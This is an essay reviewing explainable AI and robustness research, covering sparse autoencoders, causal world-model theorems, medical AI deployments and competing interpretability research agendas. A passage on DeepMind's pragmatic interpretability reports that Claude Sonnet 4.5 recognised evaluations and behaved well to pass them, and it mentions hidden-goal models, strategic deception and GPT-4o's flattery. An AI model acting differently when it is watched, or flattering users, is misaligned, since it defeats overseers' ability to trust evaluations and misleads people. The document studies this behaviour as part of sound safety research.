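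Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring unexpected behaviour. Marks objected that the probe experiment tested a general idea about classifiers that use few concepts, not the quality of the autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people approve or reject features, as in SHIFT.

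The DeepMind researchers replied that their decision also rested on several other failures, and that a large gap on a task as important as detecting harmful requests was still evidence against the tool. But they also concede in the report that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on shifted data. The objection is also strong because the researchers had already used human judgement of the features to clean the data, which helped both probes. The experiment is good evidence against using sparse probes as automatic protection from shifts, but weaker evidence against using autoencoders to look for shortcuts.

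### Explanations that small changes or dishonest designers can alter

All these repairs assume that the explanation describes the model correctly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that small changes to an image can greatly alter its heatmap while leaving the prediction the same. This can happen because a function's slope can change sharply even when its value barely does. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000 × x₂). At x₂ = 0, the gradient for x₂ is 10. If x₂ increases by about 0.003, the gradient becomes −10 but the output stays the same. A gradient-based explanation would give x₂ a strong positive influence at the first point and a strong negative one at the second, although x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.02. The two-cue classifier does not have this problem on the log-odds scale because its slope is the same everywhere.

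A dishonest designer can exploit the fact that methods such as LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with classifiers that detected such inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. In the X-ray example, suppose an explanation method hides a cue by setting it to zero, a value that never occurs in a real image. The designer keeps the original rule for real images but uses the score 4.33 × opacity whenever a cue is zero. For an image with both cues, the Shapley values become 4.33 for the opacity and 0 for the marker, even though every real diagnosis still follows the marker.

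This trick works only when the cues agree. For an image with a marker and no opacity, the marker's value is again 2.944, so an auditor who looked at several kinds of image could discover the trick. Replacing the marker with its real "absent" value instead of zero would also expose it, because the diagnosis would reverse. An auditor should therefore test the model on realistic altered inputs that the designer did not choose.

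Even an honest, stable explanation may hold only on familiar data. Suppose the classifier that diagnoses pneumonia if there is an opacity or a marker is described more simply as "diagnoses pneumonia if there is a marker". This description is wrong only for images with an opacity and no marker, so it matches 88.5% of the classifier's decisions at the original hospital but only 75% at the new one. Accounts of a network's internal workings can have a similar limitation. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms could account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on a grammar task. But the features in the early layers mostly responded to specific words, and the researchers had no reason to expect those features to carry over to sentences with other words, so they left the early layers out when they measured how well the account held on new sentences.

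### Whether robust systems must learn causes

If robustness required knowledge of causes, explanation and robustness would be more closely connected than these repairs suggest. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the claim that robustness requires this knowledge. They use "agent" to mean anything that makes decisions to achieve a good outcome, including a classifier. A causal model is a graph of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

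The X-ray example shows why such knowledge matters. Suppose a new treatment cures a random share of pneumonia patients before their X-rays, and an agent must diagnose an image with a marker and no opacity. Pneumonia is the better diagnosis until the treatment cures enough patients. If staff attach the marker because a patient has pneumonia, cured patients will not have one, and the agent should switch diagnoses once the treatment cures more than 65% of patients. If the marker instead comes from the patient's ward, and pneumonia is more common on some wards, cured patients will still have it, and the agent should switch at 16%. Both causal explanations fit the original training data equally well. An agent that chooses correctly at every cure rate must have the right one, and an observer could identify it from the rate at which the agent switches.

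Richens and Everitt generalise this argument. They consider shifts caused by local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, and by random mixtures of these interventions. They prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the best policies under all such shifts determine the causal model of every variable that affects the utility. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own. If this regret never exceeds a small δ, an observer can still recover an approximate model, although it may miss weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies.

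The theorem has two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not influence the variables that determine its utility, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment. The best policy must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to know them. The agent is told what has changed, which makes the result stronger, because an agent that is not told needs at least the same knowledge.

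The range of shifts is demanding because the agent must cope with local interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. A classifier that uses only the opacity works at both hospitals in the example, but it would fail with a poor scanner, so its success at two hospitals does not show that it has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned only part of the causal model. They tested whether causal models could be recovered in 1,000 simulated environments, each with just two hidden yes-or-no variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals. It also proves that the result does not extend to agents that consider only immediate results, which can be optimal without learning how their actions change the world.

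Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model, and that people could always extract an interpretable model from a sufficiently robust system. Their theorem shows only that the agent's decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as a causal model, not that the network stores this information in a readable form. To extract it, people would have to name the variables and find out what the agent would do under a great many interventions, and Richens and Everitt leave efficient methods to future work. A causal graph with thousands of variables might still be incomprehensible to a doctor, and even a readable one would show how diseases, wards and markers influence one another, not which parts of an X-ray led the network to its diagnosis.

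## What happened when systems were put to use

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers a precisely defined set of changes, but hospitals cannot know in advance every change their software will face. A nurse may take a photograph in a dim room, or a doctor may act before the software raises an alert. The best-documented deployments are in medicine, where researchers can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. In several of them, the system failed even though the model did what its developers had trained it to do.

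### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

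Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. Staff who checked every alert would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The article also reported that Epic disputed the study.

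In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when training the model. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh thought this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

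A second Michigan team then asked how much the model knew before the doctors did. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes their analysis of 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All those made during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
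| Only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs, such as tests and treatments, reveal that a clinician is already worried. Unlike most shortcuts, this one can work at every hospital. If technicians in the X-ray example attached the marker only after a doctor had diagnosed pneumonia, the marker would agree with the diagnosis in any hospital's finished records, and the two-cue classifier would pass a test on outside data. But no patient still waiting for a diagnosis would have a marker, so the classifier would label all of them as not having pneumonia and be right half of the time.

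The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. It did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the external tests that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

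### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that addressed some of these criticisms and that each hospital could fine-tune on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in daily use. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently in the background. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

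Most of its alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of these cases, the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163, so only 13% of flagged visits involve sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than intended, without warning from the software.

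The AUC also leaves out some of the patients who most need an early warning. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local data. It also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

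### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. Google had a model that was more than 90% accurate in laboratory tests and could, in principle, produce a result within ten minutes.

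For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The system was designed to reject poor-quality photographs, and it rejected more than a fifth of those it received, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses often worked in poor light and scanned dozens of patients an hour. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%, so the burden was probably very uneven.

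Rejecting these photographs was in line with NIST's knowledge limits principle, but the procedure that followed a rejection caused harm. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed this procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

Alongside this fieldwork, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The same system could therefore match or beat specialists and still frustrate nurses and patients. A hospital that looked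 only at accuracy would have approved it without noticing the problem with rejected photographs.

### X-ray models that learned the source

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia classifiers that were research models and not in use, but similar to what a hospital might have bought. An early version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reported that the classifiers performed significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

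Two years later, researchers were building similar models to detect COVID-19, and many used data with a much worse flaw. Their positive images came from one collection and their negative images from another, so a model could get nearly every answer right by recognising the collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether models did this. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that they built a model representative of those in dozens of studies and produced hundreds of slightly different versions, since models can learn different rules by chance during training. The models performed worse on new datasets. Using explanation methods, the team found that the models relied partly on text markers and other features unrelated to the disease.

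Better training can help with some of these shortcuts. Radiographers take chest X-rays from the front or from the back, and often take them from the front when patients are too ill to stand, so the view itself hints at disease. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained alongside a second network, which is trained to predict the view from the classifier's output. Training penalises the classifier whenever the second network predicts the view correctly. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary classifier and earlier methods for handling such cues.

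But this works only if the training data contain sick and healthy patients in both views. In the flawed COVID-19 data, every real sign of the disease also identifies which collection an image came from. A classifier trained not to reveal the collection would therefore also have to ignore the disease. No training objective can fix this without further information, but collecting positive and negative images from the same hospitals would.

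### A large trial of mammography

The strongest evidence of success comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

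The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
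| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although Lund University emphasises in its announcement that there were 12% fewer. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20% and did so, which is a valuable result for a method that saves almost half of the reading.

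The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, followed by 82 and 93 interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%. The concern about harmless cancers is less serious because the gain was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, but only longer follow-up can settle it.

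Several features of the trial probably helped. The task was narrow, the images came from standard equipment, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software assigned a second reader to the highest-risk cases, so a mammogram it wrongly scored as low risk usually missed only the second reading. But MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it can't show which feature mattered most. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Another country would need to do its own check before assuming the same results.

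The American experiment with deliberately biased models showed that a human check is not enough by itself. The radiologists in MASAI had a good model, a familiar task and a fixed procedure for combining their judgement with the model's score.

### When the public asks a language model

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

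When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than people who used their normal sources. Some left out important details, and some did not pick up the model's correct suggestions.

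These models are now old, and a newer one might generate better questions. But the tested models could already produce most of the right answers, so a higher medical exam score would not show that this problem had gone away. Researchers would have to test the new model with people again. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or worse.

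### Who uses explanations at work

None of these deployments tested the effect of explanations. The marks in MASAI come closest, since they showed radiologists where to look, but the trial did not measure their effect separately. The only explanations that affected a result were those DeGrave and colleagues used to investigate their models, and these were used by researchers rather than doctors or patients.

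For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the explanations in use helped the engineers who built the models find and fix faults. Few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. Unlike a loan applicant, an engineer can check a doubtful explanation by running the model again, and can change the model.

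Later evidence, such as the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, is similar, but it comes from small or selective samples. Lending rules and European law require explanations, but interviews with developers cannot show whether those explanations help anyone contest a decision. Finding that out would require following the applicants.

### Which failures better methods could have prevented

The cases had different causes, and better machine learning would have helped with only some of them:

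| Case | Main cause | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First Epic model | Labels and inputs that depended on doctors' actions | Better labels, and tests on predictions made before treatment |
| Thai eye clinics | Changed inputs, made worse by the workflow | Training on clinic photographs, and specialist review of rejected ones |
| Pneumonia and COVID-19 X-rays | A changed relation between the source and the diagnosis | Balanced data, tests at outside hospitals and, for some cues, adversarial training |
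| Public use of language models | Poor exchange of information between person and model | Tests with real users |

Robustness research could most clearly help with the X-ray models, because the developers had a sensible target but the wrong rule for reaching it. In Thailand, training on darker photographs might have reduced rejections, but no training can recover a blood vessel that the camera failed to record. Sending patients to another clinic was a workflow decision, which the researchers could change without changing the model.

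The first Epic model is harder to classify. The relation between its inputs and answers changed between two moments in the same patient's stay, rather than between two hospitals. A method that made the model equally accurate at every hospital could have preserved the fault. The developers needed to decide what the alarm was for, and then score it only when an alarm could still change the treatment.

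None of these teams traced a failure to someone misreading or ignoring an explanation. Such failures may still be common, since the studies were not designed to find them.

An explanation might have exposed the fault in the first Epic model. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the two-cue classifier does, and its inputs included antibiotics. Anyone who could read the weights and knew that hospitals treat sepsis with antibiotics would have had reason to ask whether the alarm came too late. But the model was proprietary, and Singh concluded that hospitals need more open-source models, which outsiders can easily test and hospitals can switch off if they aren't useful.

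## Competing proposals for the missing foundational research

Anyone who could read the weights of Epic's first sepsis model might have spotted its fault, but people can't read the weights of most modern models in this way. Many researchers think dependable explanations will take more than another explanation method, but they disagree about whether the field most needs agreed definitions, practical results or scientific knowledge of how networks work. Robustness researchers, by contrast, need to find out what has changed at a new site before they choose a remedy.

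### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In a briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), DARPA asked for models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and a psychological account of what makes an explanation effective. It planned to evaluate the results on problems in data analysis and autonomous systems.

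A progress report with the same title, by Gunning (2017), lists what users want to know about an AI system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. An explanation method alone cannot answer all of these questions, because a system's failures also depend on the conditions in which people use it.

The retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the programme's goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha put the aim better in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, where they wrote that users should trust the systems appropriately, since more trust is not always an improvement. The programme would have met that aim if its explanations led users to accept more of a system's correct outputs and fewer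 of its wrong ones.

Public funding for such research continues. For example, a programme on safe and explainable AI at ARPA-H, a US health research agency, helped fund *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes what researchers should do next.

### Many methods, few definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI researchers have worked in the wrong order, by developing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They support this with two surveys. The first covers 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They give the period as 2023–2024, although their results also include a conference from 2025. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed:

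| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrates a concrete practical effect in experiments | 76% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Defines explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the roughly 12,000 answers by hand, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would matter most for the smallest figures. If the errors were spread evenly, 12% of the papers in a collection with no formal definitions would appear to contain one. But errors of this size could not explain the whole gap between 77% and 11%.

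Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise post-hoc explanations, but only a quarter of the surveyed papers claimed to be mainly about these, while half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design. The complaint that explanations rarely change anything also seems to conflict with the 76% of papers that reported a practical effect. Both could be true if effects in experiments seldom carry over into real work, but a survey of what papers claim cannot show whether they do.

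The second survey had 43 respondents. Moshkovitz and colleagues base their main figures on the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Fifteen of these (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found it hard to explain the results to users. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. More respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

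This sample is small and volunteers may differ from other users, so the 44.1% is only a rough estimate. About 70% of the respondents worked in academia, which makes the survey weak evidence about industry. The other nine respondents used only interpretable models. All nine found them moderately or significantly helpful, which fits the case for such models, but three also did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

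### Four challenges and a checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues divide the missing work into four connected challenges. The first is to define what an explanation is for and what its settings mean, such as the width in LIME or the sparsity of an autoencoder. The second is to specify which properties an explanation needs for its purpose, since faithfulness is rarely enough. The third is evaluation, where they want researchers to treat an automatic score as a hypothesis. If a stability score is supposed to identify useful explanations, researchers should check whether people do a particular task better with the explanations that score well. The fourth is application, where researchers should specify what a person can change after reading the explanation, who has the authority to change it, and how the change reaches the model.

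They turn this into a checklist for papers:

- Define the goal precisely, including who will use the explanation.
- Make claims that an experiment could refute.
- Test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal.
- Describe a concrete use.
- Evaluate the explanation in its intended setting, with people.

A paper on heatmaps for the two-cue classifier could meet these demands by claiming that engineers who see the heatmaps remove the marker before release more often than those who see only test scores, whereas a claim that heatmaps "help trust" would not be enough.

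Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that existing methods are too poor to build foundations on. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about those methods, and could be goals and tests that later methods have to meet. The second is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. They agree, but expect clear principles to save more effort in the long run. The third is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving on shared benchmarks, while XAI researchers have no comparable sign of progress.

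That last reply is persuasive, but it leaves open what the sign should be. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account, Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's lead authors, hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet. The paper rejects a single universal benchmark for evaluations with people, because tasks and users differ. Anyone designing a shared challenge would also have to decide which claim an explanation makes, because Shanklin and colleagues prove that reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

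If an automatic score, fixed in advance for one task, correctly predicted which explanations improve people's decisions in new experiments, that would be better evidence for the advice than more definitions and user studies in future papers. Those would show only that researchers had followed the advice. Researchers could measure the improvement in decisions with the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues.

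### Judging research by the decisions it changes

Orgad and colleagues agree that the field lacks standards of evaluation more than it lacks methods, but they would judge research mainly by its results outside interpretability. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions towards a goal beyond interpretability, such as safety or accuracy. A decision counts only if people would not have made it without the insight.

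This condition is hard to meet. Suppose an explanation shows that the two-cue classifier relies on the marker, and an engineer withdraws the classifier from the new hospital. Fifty confirmed diagnoses would have exposed the failure and led to the same decision. The explanation made a difference only if it led the engineer to do something the diagnoses alone might not have suggested, such as erasing the marker and retraining.

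Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not just with each other, and cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for controlling language models on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. They also ask whether a repair leaves other abilities intact and whether a finding carries over to other models.

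Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics study as one of their successful examples. In it, Agia and colleagues estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot, removed the harmful ones, and achieved leading results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues concede that such cases are a small part of the literature. They blame reviewers who reward new methods over applications, and they note that most methods need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

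A list of successes is limited evidence because it leaves out the projects in which interpretability did not help. A controlled comparison would be more convincing. Researchers could give teams of developers models with hidden faults, but provide interpretability tools to only some of them. The proposal would succeed if the teams with the tools repaired more faults in the same time and their repairs also held under new conditions.

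### Proxy tasks instead of complete understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, changed direction. The team studies the computations inside models and had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for goals it cannot yet test. The team tries simple methods first and develops new ones only when those fail. Its members can also explore out of curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that a proxy task can confirm.

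Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the remedy. Researchers compared the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was in a test with those for a prompt saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference v from the activations h during the tests:

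h′ = h − v.

After the subtraction, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method did not require a complete account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because the subtraction could have changed more than the model's awareness of the test. Google DeepMind names such side effects as a central difficulty in this kind of work.

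The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. In the first half of 2024, it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but this taught it little about whether the features were useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with ordinary probes on shifted data. It now prefers simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

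In the personal blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a measured gain can replace understanding. Researchers who study a model's internals must do extra work while competing with people who only try to raise the score. The projects that survive are then the ones that raised it, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. For example, a team could raise accuracy at the new hospital by adding its images to the training data, without noticing the marker or foreseeing the failure at the clinic with the poor scanner.

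DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This answers Yogesh for tasks of that kind, but not for projects that people judge only by performance.

Proxy tasks also have a robustness problem, because the best method on today's models may not be the best on later ones, just as the marker's link to pneumonia may not hold at the next hospital. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. To test the programme, the team could rank several methods on current models, publish the ranking, and check whether it holds for models built later.

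### Basic science of model internals

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replies to DeepMind with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, craftsmen near Venice made useful spectacles from it. Galileo used the same glass to make telescopes, pointed one at the sky for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, whose laboratory studies the internals of language models, thinks AI offers a similar chance because, for the first time, scientists have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart.

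One reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he already hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings him closer to DeepMind, which also allows exploration but wants an early check on whether it is leading anywhere. They still disagree, largely about how long researchers should pursue an important question before they need a practical result. Galileo's story cannot settle this, because it describes one famous success and not the many investigations that found nothing. Bau and Nanda also have some common ground, since both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

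Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field in more detail. Some sceptics think that large networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that people built these networks and can inspect them completely, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, which biologists continue to study. Others say that interpretability has produced no improvements. He cites induction heads, components that help a language model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Their discovery led to better designs for another family of networks.

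Potts also responds to the case for scale with an example. Early language models recorded the position of each word in a way that worked poorly for long texts, and making the old design bigger would not have been enough to fix this. Researchers found the problem by studying the models closely, and designed alternatives that helped make much longer inputs possible.

These replies depend partly on a broad definition of interpretability. When Potts discusses past improvements, he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. But when he discusses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering, he treats interpretability as having played no meaningful part, although informal analysis found the cause. The broad definition would make this case a success for interpretability, while the narrow one might exclude some of his earlier examples.

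Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in AI safety. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on extensive tests of its behaviour, while making a serious long-term investment in interpretability. The Sonnet 4.5 case, which DeepMind described four months later, may be the kind of story he wanted, although DeepMind presents it as a success in working with a model's internals rather than in understanding them.

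The basic-science programme would have a clear success if researchers used knowledge of a network's internals to predict a failure that behavioural tests had missed, and the failure then occurred. Without such predictions, the programme is hard to judge because its supporters can always say the benefits will come later.

### Defining interpretability through symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that the field first needs a mathematical definition of interpretability. They call a definition "actionable" if people can derive rules for building models from it; Orgad and colleagues use the word differently. They propose four symmetries, which are properties that stay the same under some transformation, and call a model interpretable for a particular person if it satisfies all four.

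The first is inference equivariance. Let f be the model, g the person's mental version of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. For every input x,

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x)).

The person must reach the same answer whether they translate the input and reason about it or run the model and translate its output. For the two-cue classifier, someone could check this with four cases. But even black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly describe this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

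The other three symmetries are meant to make the check possible:

- Information invariance: a much smaller summary Z of the input keeps everything that matters for the output. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that the full input X reveals nothing more about the output Y once Z is known.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation preserves meaning, so what the model represents as an opacity is also what the radiologist calls an opacity.
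- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the person can reason about. A student who knows only straight-line relationships could not follow a quadratic rule, but a researcher might.

Under this definition, Barbiero and colleagues reject standard feature attributions because they do not guarantee a smaller summary, and decision trees on raw pixels because pixels are not human concepts. They also reject sparse autoencoders and other concept-based models if an arbitrary network connects the concepts to the output.

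Some researchers believe that interpretability can have no universal definition because it depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user. This is a good answer, but they only hypothesise that the four are sufficient, and they leave most of the derivation of other desirable properties to future research. Their definition also does not rule out shortcuts. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia whenever a marker is present would satisfy all four symmetries for any radiologist who can recognise the marker.

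Proofs that familiar properties follow from the symmetries would show that the definition is mathematically useful. To show that it describes human understanding, researchers would need to use it to predict which models people can simulate correctly, then test those predictions on people who had not seen the models before.

### What robustness research needs to settle

Robustness researchers can measure accuracy after a shift, which gives them a clear signal that XAI researchers lack, but they have trouble predicting which method will help. One task is to find out which assumptions a hospital can check about what stays fixed during a shift, and what resources the checks would take.

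Some checks require few labels. If the change at the new hospital were a covariate shift, patients whose images show an opacity and no marker would have the same 17.4% risk of pneumonia as in training. Ten confirmed diagnoses for such images would then include about two cases of pneumonia, but at the new hospital they would include about eight. The hospital would find ten such images among roughly 40 patients. If the change were a pure label shift, 95% of patients with pneumonia would still have the marker. The hospital should then find about 19 markers among 20 patients with pneumonia, but it would find about ten. These checks apply only to this hospital at this time, and no one can run them for a hospital that has not yet provided any labels.

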